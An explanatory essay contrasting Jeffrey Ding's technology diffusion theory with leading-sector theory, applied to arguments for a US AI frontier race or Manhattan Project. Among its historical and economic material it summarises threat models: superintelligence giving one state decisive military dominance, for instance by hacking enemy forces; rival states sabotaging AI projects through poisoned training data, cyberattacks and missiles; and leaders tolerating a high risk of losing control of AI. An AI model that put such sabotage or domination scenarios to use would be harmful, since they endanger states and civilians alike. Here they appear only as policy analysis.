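# Technology Diffusion Theory and the Case Against an AI Frontier Race

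## Technology, productivity and power between states

Technology diffusion theory is an account of why some countries overtake others as the world's leading economic power. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who has done most to develop it, attributes their rise mainly to how widely they use new technology across their economies, and much less to whether they invented it. The theory now figures in a dispute over artificial intelligence (AI). Some people want the United States to race for the most capable AI systems, or to build them through a megaproject, a large state-led programme usually modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project. They assume that the first country to build such systems will gain lasting power over its rivals. Ding argues from economic history that being first does not secure that power.

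The dispute depends on the difference between innovation and diffusion. Innovation is creating technologies that are new to the world. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its potential users, here usually the firms and people of one country. A country can be good at one and poor at the other, so it is useful to distinguish its innovation capacity from its diffusion capacity.

An invention can long precede its economic effect, as the electrical generator did. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, dates the generator to 1871 and observes that American industry did not electrify widely until decades later. The economic effect of electricity thus came about half a century after the invention.

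Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the usual definition in 1995, and *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) restates its three properties: the technology is pervasive, improves over time, and leads to complementary innovation, meaning further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Importance alone does not qualify a technology. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare and diplomacy, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) points out that few people count them as general-purpose, because their uses are so narrow.

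The category of general purpose technologies is loosely defined. Published lists include the waterwheel, lasers and the factory system. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) worry that history may not be long enough to contain so many separate revolutions, and they suspect that some entries derive from more fundamental breakthroughs. They keep electric power near the top because it is more pervasive than most of the others.

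### How American factories electrified

A nineteenth-century factory usually ran on one steam engine or water wheel. This turned long metal rods, called line shafts, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so one broken shaft could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work, and how all the shafting turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use.

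Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began to sell power. At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old belts and pulleys. In the 1890s some firms moved to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one cluster of machines. The last step was "unit drive", with a motor on every machine and no shafts. Devine found no comprehensive data on which factories used which system, but he inferred from engineers' debates, machine designs and the growth of the power companies that unit drive became predominant only after the First World War.

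Electrification helped factories mainly by letting them reorganise production. Cheaper power was the obvious reason to electrify, but fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a finished product, so even a large saving hardly mattered. Once the shafts and belts were gone, managers could place machines in the order of the work, overhead cranes could move freely, and a plant could add a wing without rehanging its shafting. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These estimates came from satisfied adopters and may be too high, but the national figures that Devine assembled also rose, though later.

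| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour of labour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the share of electric drive doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12 percent. In the following decade output per hour rose by 72 percent. The contrast is even sharper for capital, because manufacturers' output per unit of capital had fallen for forty years before it began to rise in the 1920s.

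Much of the delay in electrifying factories came from old plants that still worked. David and Wright stress that an owner with a serviceable steam-driven plant had no good reason to scrap it, and that attaching a motor to the old shafts brought few of the benefits. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts by electric motor in 1962. The machines also had to change. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their product line to individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as no more than a trend. Cheap electricity from central power stations also arrived late, mostly after 1914.

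People also had to adjust. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and supply the engineering for free, because buying the equipment alone did not guarantee higher output. Electrified plants were also easier to disrupt, which, according to David and Wright, made experienced, reliable employees more valuable.

### Total factor productivity

Output per hour is an incomplete measure of efficiency, because it also rises when a firm simply buys more machines. Economists therefore prefer total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Its growth is what remains in a simple sum:

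growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity

Suppose capital receives 30 percent of income and labour 70 percent. If capital grows by 4 percent and labour by 1 percent, they contribute 1.9 percentage points of output growth (1.2 plus 0.7). If output grows by 3 percent, the remaining 1.1 points are growth in total factor productivity. Economists can't observe this remainder directly. It includes better technology and organisation as well as every error in the other figures, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues recall an old description of it as a "measure of our ignorance".

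The 1920s also stand out on this measure. David and Wright calculate that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect if a general-purpose technology were behind it. But they reject a purely technological explanation. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had a new reason to use labour more efficiently. Investment conditions were also good. It is hard to say how much of the surge was due to electricity alone, so the episode is better evidence of how long electricity's effect was delayed than of how large it was.

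Computers later produced a similar puzzle. The economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (*New York Times Book Review*, July 12, 1987, as cited in Reed College's *Case of the Day*). *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) assessed several explanations for this "Solow paradox". One is that computers were not everywhere in economic terms, because they were still a small share of the capital stock.

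Another answer, from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is that statistics mismeasure productivity while firms reorganise around a new technology. A bank might pay a hundred employees to spend a year rebuilding its lending department around new software. Statisticians count the wages as an input but don't count the reorganised department as an output, although it is a valuable asset, so the bank seems to have become less productive. Some years later, the department handles more loans with the same staff. Statisticians see no matching rise in inputs, so they overestimate productivity growth. Plotted over time, the error first dips and then climbs, which is why the pattern is called the "productivity J-curve".

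*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) uses stock prices to estimate the value of assets that balance sheets don't record. When a firm's market value exceeds the cost of replacing its recorded assets, the paper attributes part of the difference to unrecorded ones. In the published version, this correction for computer hardware and software puts American total factor productivity 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. The estimate depends on share prices being a fair guide to real assets, so a bubble or monopoly profits would inflate it.

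The J-curve explains only part of the delay in productivity gains from electrification. In 1909, three-quarters of the capacity for driving machinery was still not electric, and correcting the statistics would not have uncovered gains from motors that nobody had yet installed. A new technology can be slow to raise measured productivity because few firms use it, or because the firms that do are still paying for the changeover. Both happened with electricity, and a low productivity figure is not enough to tell which cause is responsible.

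### From growth to power

Small differences in annual growth become large over decades. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 2 percent a year while the other grows at 1 percent, the faster one will be about 10 percent larger after ten years, a gap that one bad recession could offset. After 40 years it will be about 48 percent larger (1.02⁴⁰ ÷ 1.01⁴⁰ ≈ 1.48). If both governments spend the same share of national output on defence, the faster-growing country's annual defence budget will then also be about 48 percent larger.

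In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1988), the historian Paul Kennedy traces shifts in power between states to uneven economic growth and to technical and organisational breakthroughs that help some societies more than others. These change the balance of productive capacity. A country with more capacity can more easily pay for armaments in peacetime and supply its armies and fleets in war, so the economic shifts "gradually impinge upon the political and military balances". When a rival overtakes the leading economic power in this way, political scientists call it a power transition.

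Military commitments also affect the economy. A state that diverts too much of its wealth to its armed forces, or takes on more territory and wars than it can afford, weakens the economy that supports them. Military power can also take decades to follow economic power. In the 1930s the United States was by far the largest manufacturing nation, but it had withdrawn from most foreign commitments, and a weakened Britain and France were still at the centre of diplomacy. By Kennedy's reckoning, the military balance caught up with the economic one only around 1943. He claims a strong correlation over the long term, but allows that geography, finance and bad decisions also matter.

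Kennedy's own book shows how hard it is to make predictions from the chain linking technology, productivity and power. It appeared when Japan's rise seemed assured, but within a few years Japan's growth had stalled and the Soviet Union was falling apart. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux*, Kennedy (2023) admitted that the book might have drawn less attention if it had been published later. He stood by its central argument, that military position depends on relative productive capacity, but judged that current economic shifts had not yet directly changed the ranking of the leading states.

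### Frontier AI and transformative AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, so a system loses the label when better ones appear. A frontier lead is the time by which one country's most capable systems are ahead of another's. It measures innovation and does not by itself show how many hospitals, factories or ministries use AI.

In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues treated AI as a potential general-purpose technology. Transformative AI is a much stronger idea. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Here the term means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition depends on AI's effect on society, so a system could qualify without thinking like a human, and high intelligence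 alone would not be enough.

The two ideas are very different. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that electricity and the internal combustion engine did not on their own alter measures of human welfare as drastically as the Industrial Revolution did. They cite the economic historian Joel Mokyr's description of that revolution as a "phase transition", after which the old parameters of the economy no longer held. If AI is comparable to electricity, the slow adoption of electric motors in factories is a reasonable guide to how it will spread, but transformative AI might not follow the same timetable.

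Kennedy's chain leaves open whether a breakthrough most benefits the country that makes it or the country that uses it most. In leading-sector theory, great powers rise by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries, so the goal in AI would be to lead at the frontier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* cites the political scientist Daniel Drezner's phrase for this dominance, a "near-monopoly on innovation". In Ding's diffusion theory, great powers rise by adopting general-purpose technologies across many industries more thoroughly than their rivals, so a country could come second at the frontier and still become more powerful.

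## The case for racing to the AI frontier

Supporters of a race to the AI frontier rely on two arguments, often without distinguishing them. The older one is economic and comes from leading-sector theory. The other is that the first state to have superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could overpower every other state before the others caught up.

### From a new industry to hegemony

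In 1966 the economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the product cycle. A new product tends to appear first in a rich country, where customers can afford it and high wages make labour-saving inventions more profitable. Its design keeps changing, so the makers stay close to their customers, who have few alternatives and care little about the price. As the design settles, sales spread abroad, followed by production. Eventually the product becomes so standardised that production moves to countries with low wages, and the country that invented it starts importing it. Vernon wanted to explain trade and foreign investment, and did not offer a theory of great powers.

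In the 1970s and 1980s, the political scientist Robert Gilpin treated the early part of the cycle as a temporary monopoly whose profits help a state achieve hegemony, meaning dominance over the international system. He used the later part, when other countries learn to make the same goods, to help explain why hegemons decline. In *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), George Modelski and William Thompson argued that major innovations come in waves of roughly fifty or sixty years, each centred on one country, and traced the waves back to Song-dynasty China. In their scheme, a world power has two waves with a great war between them. Britain's were cotton and iron before the Napoleonic Wars and railways afterwards.

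Put together, the theory runs as follows:

1. Firms in one country create a new industry, and for some years foreign firms can't match them.
2. With few competitors, they charge well above cost and export widely. The profits pay for research and bigger plants, which make them harder to catch.
3. The industry grows much faster than the rest of the economy and pulls its suppliers and customers along, so national growth rises.
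4. The state taxes and borrows against the larger economy to pay for armed forces, and uses its commercial strength to shape the rules of trade and finance.
5. Foreign firms eventually copy the industry and the extra profits disappear. The country keeps its position only if the next leading industry also starts there.

Being first matters because the large profits come before imitators arrive. How much it matters depends on the size of the industry and the length of the head start. Suppose a new industry makes up 5 percent of output and grows by 10 percent a year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. After 20 years, the economy is about 18 percent larger than if the industry had also grown by 2 percent. After three years, it is only about 1 percent larger, so a rival that copied the industry by then would have lost very little. An economic case for racing therefore requires a long monopoly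 or an exceptionally important industry, and writers on AI usually claim that AI is such an industry.

### AI as the next leading industry

In *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020), Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt expected AI to transform commerce and national security over the next two decades as much as semiconductors, computers and the web had over the previous quarter century. They also thought a model of government was at stake, because AI might help the Chinese Communist Party run an authoritarian state well enough to attract imitators abroad.

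Supporters of racing to the AI frontier had two reasons for wanting to be first. First, digital platforms become more valuable as they gain users, so early American leads in smartphone software and social media are hard to overturn. Second, the country at the research frontier is the first to learn which weapons are about to become obsolete. Germany led in submarines before the First World War, but British admirals grasped the danger only in 1914, when one U-boat sank three armoured cruisers in a morning and Britain had already paid for its battle fleet.

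Their evidence about China came under six headings: consumer products, financial markets, publications and patents, international competitions, talent, and the national environment for AI. These are some of the figures:

| Indicator, about 2018–2020 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the leading mobile payment service named | 900 million (WeChat Pay) | 22 million (Apple Pay) |
| Share of world venture capital for AI | about 50% | about 40% |
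| AI patents filed in 2018 | 2.5 times the US number | – |
| Machines among the 500 fastest supercomputers | 219 | 116 |
| Computer science graduates a year | 185,000 | 65,000 |

Allison and Schmidt judged from such trends that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years, after which China would quickly pass it. They warned that patents vary in quality, and they still put America ahead in breakthrough papers. Among their indicators, payment figures measure how many people use an app, while graduates and supercomputers are inputs to research. None of them measures how many firms had put AI to productive use. Allison and Schmidt did distinguish inventing from applying. They expected a decade of breakthroughs to favour the United States and a decade of implementation to favour China, which had more data and more cheap labour to clean it.

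A year later the argument reached Congress in the *Final Report* (2021) of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and Schmidt chaired. The commissioners called technological predominance the backbone of American economic and military power, and believed that AI gives first movers a significant advantage because its advances build on one another. In their chapter on China, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they expected world leadership to go to the nation with "the most resilient and productive economic base". That is close to Kennedy's view of power, and a supporter of diffusion theory could agree with it.

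The commissioners disagreed with diffusion theory about what kind of technology AI is. They wrote that AI is "not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity", but immediately borrowed Thomas Edison's description of electricity as a "field of fields". If the comparison fails, the long delay before electric motors raised productivity is weak evidence about AI. But their only argument for rejecting the comparison was AI's breadth and power, and breadth is one of the properties that define a general-purpose technology.

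Their advice covered both innovation and use. They wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI widely by 2025, and saw the government's shortage of skilled people as the greatest obstacle. They also asked Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep the country at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for federal AI research a "modest down payment" and compared the investment to the interstate highways.

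### A China mobilised by its state

This literature portrays China as a country whose government has made AI a national goal and organised everyone else behind it. Allison and Schmidt call this a "whole-of-nation campaign". Drawing on Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers*, they begin their account in 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. They compare the shock in China to the American reaction to Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. President Xi Jinping then set targets for AI and named five companies as national champions, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Large cities competed to meet performance targets by installing road sensors and surveillance cameras.

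The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave a similar account. It found a "constellation of AI plans" for Chinese ministries, universities and companies, and concluded that China had moved faster and with more determination than the United States. The main indexes of AI development still put America ahead, but the commissioners thought China had a reasonable chance of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation within a decade. Schmidt told reporters he worried that "we are ahead but that they are catching up" (Defense One, 2021).

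Plans are weak evidence of capacity, and American readers sometimes exaggerated what China planned. According to a 2017 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, China's new strategy promised world leadership in AI by 2025. But in the timetable that Allison and Schmidt cite from Ding's testimony to Congress's China commission, China aimed to reach a world-leading level in some fields by 2025 and to become the primary centre of AI innovation only by 2030.

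That commission, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gave a more qualified account in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It listed a faltering economy and the inefficiencies of state-directed innovation among China's problems, and warned that if China overcame them, its technical progress would threaten American economic and military leadership and could tip the global balance of power.

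### A decisive lead from superintelligence

The second argument depends only on one state reaching superintelligence early enough, not on China winning a large share of a valuable industry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead that would make "complete world domination" possible. The essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates of racing usually choose milder words. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, for example, has written of "robust military superiority".

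Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of this case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, all smarter than the best humans, working on weapons day and night and making a century of military progress in less than a decade. Automated factories would produce enormous numbers of drones and missile interceptors, and economic growth might reach tens of percent a year. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader in AI could find a rival's hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, and so could destroy even its nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

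His historical model is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

The comparison depends on the predicted acceleration. If a century of progress fits into ten years, each calendar year contains ten years of ordinary progress, and a lead of two or three years equals the coalition's lead of 20 or 30. Without the acceleration, it remains a lead of two or three years. The central question is therefore whether a lead could grow in this way. The Gulf War is also an awkward example for a race to invent, because the coalition had already built its weapons in quantity and trained its soldiers to use them. For the most extreme case, Aschenbrenner answers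 that the first superintelligent systems might be enough "even before being broadly deployed", for example by hacking and disabling an enemy's forces. If he is right, diffusion through the economy would come too late to matter.

He also wants a lead for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that it can control its systems, but one only two months ahead would be afraid to pause. Once America was clearly winning, it could offer its rivals a share of AI's peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for limits on dangerous uses.

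In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated China's models as no better than those of second-tier American laboratories, and he expected an all-out Chinese effort only "if and when" the Communist Party recognised what was at stake. His evidence is about what China could do if it made that effort. It could already make chips with 7-nanometre technology, at perhaps two to three times the cost of Nvidia's for the same performance. In ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thought power would limit the largest computing centres more than chips would. It could also steal American laboratories' methods, which were badly guarded. This evidence is a reason to take a possible Chinese programme seriously, but it doesn't establish that one existed.

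### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

In *The Project*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of building advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He considered AI "more like nukes than the internet" and thought no start-up could keep it safe from Chinese spies.

In November 2024, five months after the series appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar proposal its main recommendation to Congress, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be the first to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the news outlet MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, able to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The goal was thus the frontier system itself, and the commission wanted the Pentagon to give the work national priority.

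The US-China commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI, but its evidence for a close race concerned emerging technologies as a group. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's judgement that the US and China are "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one technology to another. The commission's chapter likewise treats AI alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries as Chinese priorities, and progress across these fields doesn't show whether Beijing was trying to build AGI. The proposal nevertheless suited the mood in Washington, where Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described a bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI.

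*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) took up the commission's call but put secrecy first. It accepts that superintelligence could give its owner an "unmatched strategic advantage", but says Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If so, speed is useless without security, because a rival could steal whatever lead it produced. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* that pooling American computing power in one organisation could alone bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

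President Donald Trump used the same comparison in November 2025, in the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission. The order describes a race for global technology dominance and likens the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It differs from what the commission had asked for, directing the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models in one platform and use it for research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and critical materials. The aim is to speed up discovery and so gain technological and strategic leadership. The order assumes that being first is valuable and presents no evidence about China's progress. Despite the wartime comparison, it belongs mostly with the economic argument, and it is partly a diffusion programme because it applies AI to other sciences.

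### Dissent among the racers

Some of the strongest opposition to a Manhattan Project comes from people who accept that superintelligence could be decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says a state with sole control of it might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI, and Schmidt is the former Google executive who chaired the 2021 commission.

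Hendrycks and colleagues object that if China believed an American project was about to succeed, it would have strong reason to sabotage the project before America could use it to conquer its rivals, and that America would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. Spies could tamper with training data, hackers could attack the cooling of a computing centre or a nearby power station, and missiles would be a last resort. Satellites would easily spot a huge desert site. Burying it could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

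They also fear that a race would make governments accept a high risk of losing control of their own AI systems. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that leaders in an AI race would tolerate a risk above 10 percent if they saw defeat as the alternative.

Aschenbrenner foresaw that states might be tempted to attack a rival's computing centres. He proposed guarding the centres, building a clear lead and then offering a deal. He and Hendrycks and colleagues therefore disagree largely about whether a state can protect a project for long enough to benefit from it. If sabotage is as easy as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, the prospect of one state gaining a decisive lead gives its rivals a reason to sabotage the project, which makes the lead harder to obtain.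 Hendrycks and colleagues still support competition through domestic chip production, and they expect successful adoption of AI to be "a determining factor in national strength".

Schmidt went further in an August 2025 *New York Times* essay with the technology analyst Selina Xu. They warned that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was leading it to neglect uses for existing AI, and that America could fall behind China, which was more interested in applying the technology. Schmidt still wanted the United States to win. In 2021 his commission had asked for large new sums to keep the country's lead in innovation, but by 2025 he thought the country could lose the competition by pursuing the frontier too narrowly.

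### Washington and Beijing after the 2026 summits

The American and Chinese governments have both interpreted new events as part of a race. *The "AI Arms Race" is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares reactions to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". China's state news agency Xinhua celebrated an "arrival out of nowhere". DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia chips made to comply with American export controls. American officials took this as proof that the controls had gaps, while Xinhua took it as proof that they had failed. Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which people later cite as proof of the race. This is a good reason to distrust official claims about who is ahead, but being ahead could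 still be valuable.

The language changed somewhat in the autumn of 2026. After Xi visited Washington in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House was by then calling the technology "superintelligence". After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

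US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Both governments now describe AI as a shared danger, but nothing they have announced requires either to slow down. Aschenbrenner had expected China to negotiate only once it knew it had lost the race. Talks began sooner, but they have not yet produced the binding limits he thought impossible while the race was close.

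## The case that advantage comes from spreading technology

Jeffrey Ding agrees with leading-sector theorists that technological revolutions change which country leads the world economy, but disagrees about how. He explains his alternative in most detail in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), the Oxford doctoral thesis behind his 2024 book.

Ding wants to explain why one great power sustains faster productivity growth than its rivals for decades. He defines a great power as an economy that is both large and efficient. Switzerland has a higher output per head than the United States but is too small to count. China may have had the world's largest economy during the first industrial revolution, but it used its surplus to support a large and poor population. Ding measures productivity instead of the usual alternatives because export figures and counts of world-leading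 firms cover only part of an economy, and rates of innovation don't measure whether anyone uses the new technology.

### From an invention to a lead in productivity

Ding's argument starts with the arrival of a general-purpose technology, which many industries could use but few can use profitably at first. A hospital and a steelworks, for example, need different equipment and procedures before the technology is of much use to either.

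A country that invents a technology does not keep it to itself for long, because firms in other advanced economies can copy or license it. Ding thinks this limits the inventor's advantage even in pharmaceuticals, where patent protection is strictest. He cites research from the 1980s finding that imitation explained more of the differences in long-run growth among advanced economies than innovation did. With electric power, for example, the United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884, but by 1913 America had more than twice the alternating-current generating capacity of Germany, its nearest competitor.

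Once all the rivals have the technology, their advantage depends on how quickly and thoroughly their industries adapt to it. This takes decades, because firms have to develop complementary inventions, reorganise their work and train people. Countries whose institutions make these changes easier become more productive in many industries, so their economies grow faster overall. If the difference in growth lasts long enough, the faster-growing country becomes the leading economic power. Ding then relies on Kennedy's link between productive capacity and military strength.

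The argument would fail if rivals could not obtain the technology, or if most of the gains went to the industry that makes it. It would also fail if all advanced economies adapted at about the same speed, since none would then gain an advantage over the others.

### Timing, advantage and breadth

The two theories differ on when a new technology helps growth most. William Thompson, a leading-sector theorist, thought the greatest stimulus might come early, while the new industry is expanding rapidly. Abraham Newman and John Zysman compare this pattern to people picking up money scattered on the ground, largest notes first. Ding compares a general-purpose technology to a seed, borrowing from the economists Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg, who wrote of "a time to sow" and "a time to reap". In his account, the largest gains come late, after firms have paid for new equipment and training.

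Leading-sector theory and Ding's diffusion theory also differ on where a country needs to be ahead. In leading-sector theory, it needs to lead in innovation, and Modelski and Thompson expect the pioneer's advantage to fade as imitation turns a radical new industry into a routine part of the world economy. Ding expects the productivity gap between countries to open up during that same process, because some countries come to use the technology routinely in far more of their industries than others do.

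Growth also differs in breadth. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished growth that comes up in a few places, like mushrooms, from growth that raises the whole economy, like yeast. Suppose the industry that makes a new technology accounts for 3 percent of national output. If the industry doubles in size, it adds 3 percent to output, and if the technology also makes the other 97 percent of the economy a tenth more productive, that adds another 9.7 percent. A country that imported the technology would miss the first gain but could still have the second, which is about three times as large.

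Both theories start from the idea that a few technologies matter far more than the rest, and both lists include electricity. But cotton textiles and cars count as leading sectors because those industries grew fast and became very large, although neither has uses in most other industries. Ding includes machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, because advances in them changed how many other industries made their goods, even though the machine tool industry was not new in the mid-nineteenth century and never came close to being the largest.

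These differences let researchers test the theories against each other. If leading-sector theory is right, the rising country should dominate production of the new technology, and its growth should come early and from a few industries. If Ding is right, growth should come later and from many industries, and the rising country should lead in using the technology, whether or not it led in inventing it.

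### Coordination and scarce skills

One obstacle to diffusion is that the makers and users of a general-purpose technology depend on each other's investments. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who gave the usual definition of such technologies, analysed this problem in 1995. For example, a company that makes industrial sensors could develop a version for food factories, but this would be profitable only if many factories bought it. The factories wouldn't want to redesign their production lines until good sensors existed, so each side would wait for the other.

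The users also affect one another. When one factory buys sensors, it helps pay for improvements that benefit other factories, but they pay it nothing in return. Makers and users therefore tend to invest less than would be worthwhile for the economy as a whole.

The other obstacle is a shortage of people who can adapt the technology to a particular workplace, then maintain and update it. A few brilliant inventors can't do this for thousands of firms, so Ding gives the main role to ordinary engineers. He calls them "tweakers" and "implementers", terms he takes from the economic historians Ralf Meisenzahl and Joel Mokyr.

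His answer to both obstacles is skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology. Training more people reduces the shortage. It also helps makers and users coordinate, because engineers who have learned the same methods can more easily exchange designs and agree on standards. Textbooks can spread a solution from one factory to factories in other industries. Engineers who work for users can also tell the makers which improvements would be most valuable.

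Ding gives particular weight to new engineering disciplines, such as electrical engineering, chemical engineering and computer science, which turn scattered practical knowledge into something colleges can teach. In chemicals, he would look more at which country had more chemical engineers than at which had better chemists. Leading-sector theory suggests the opposite priority, because a country needs outstanding scientists to monopolise innovation.

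Skill infrastructure is one of several institutions that help a technology spread, along with others such as industry standards bodies, which also pass information between makers and users. Ding concentrates on skills because the other institutions need trained people too, and he treats skill infrastructure as an indicator of how well they all work. He sets aside property rights and basic infrastructure because all the advanced economies already have them, though they can help explain why some countries are rich and others poor.

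A correlation between the number of engineers and adoption would not be enough to support this explanation, because adoption can also increase the supply of engineers. Industries that already use a technology hire more engineers, and colleges respond by opening more courses. The evidence is stronger where a country expanded its training before it pulled ahead in adoption.

Some scholars think foreign threats explain more than training does. Vernon Ruttan argued that countries need war, or the threat of major war, to develop general-purpose technologies. Mark Zachary Taylor proposed that governments innovate more when threats from abroad outweigh rivalries at home, because leaders can then overrule groups that resist change. If they are right, fear of losing a technological race could make a country adapt faster. Ding replies that institutions often stay the same under enormous pressure. Kathleen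 Thelen found continuity in Germany's vocational training system through two lost world wars, foreign occupation, and the rise and fall of fascism. This example shows that threats do not always change institutions, though they could still help in other cases.

### Late adoption and light use

Countries can fall behind by adopting a technology late or by using little of it afterward. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measures the delay and the amount of use separately for 25 technologies, from mechanical cotton spindles to the internet, in 139 countries.

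Comin and Mestieri's method relies on the shape of diffusion curves, which plot each country's use of a technology, relative to the size of its economy, over time. On a logarithmic scale, the curves have much the same shape everywhere. Late adoption shifts a country's curve to the right by an amount they call the adoption lag. They measure intensity of use by the vertical shift, since a country that uses the technology less has a lower curve. They also adjust for richer countries buying more of everything, so low intensity means low use even for a country's income.

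The average adoption lag was 42 years, although it fell from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet. Average intensity of use outside the West was 47 percent of the Western level. Countries adopted personal computers at similar times but used them to very different degrees. In a sample of 62 countries, the middle 80 percent adopted them between 11 and 17 years after their invention, which Comin and Mestieri date to 1973. For intensity of use, the middle 80 percent ranged from about a quarter of the Western average to about 5 percent above it.

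Over two centuries, poor countries' adoption lags came closer to those of rich countries, but the gap in intensity of use widened. Comin and Mestieri (2018) conclude that differences in adoption lags account for a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and that differences in intensity account for the divergence in the twentieth. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. A model of economic growth using their estimates of diffusion reproduced about three-quarters of this increase.

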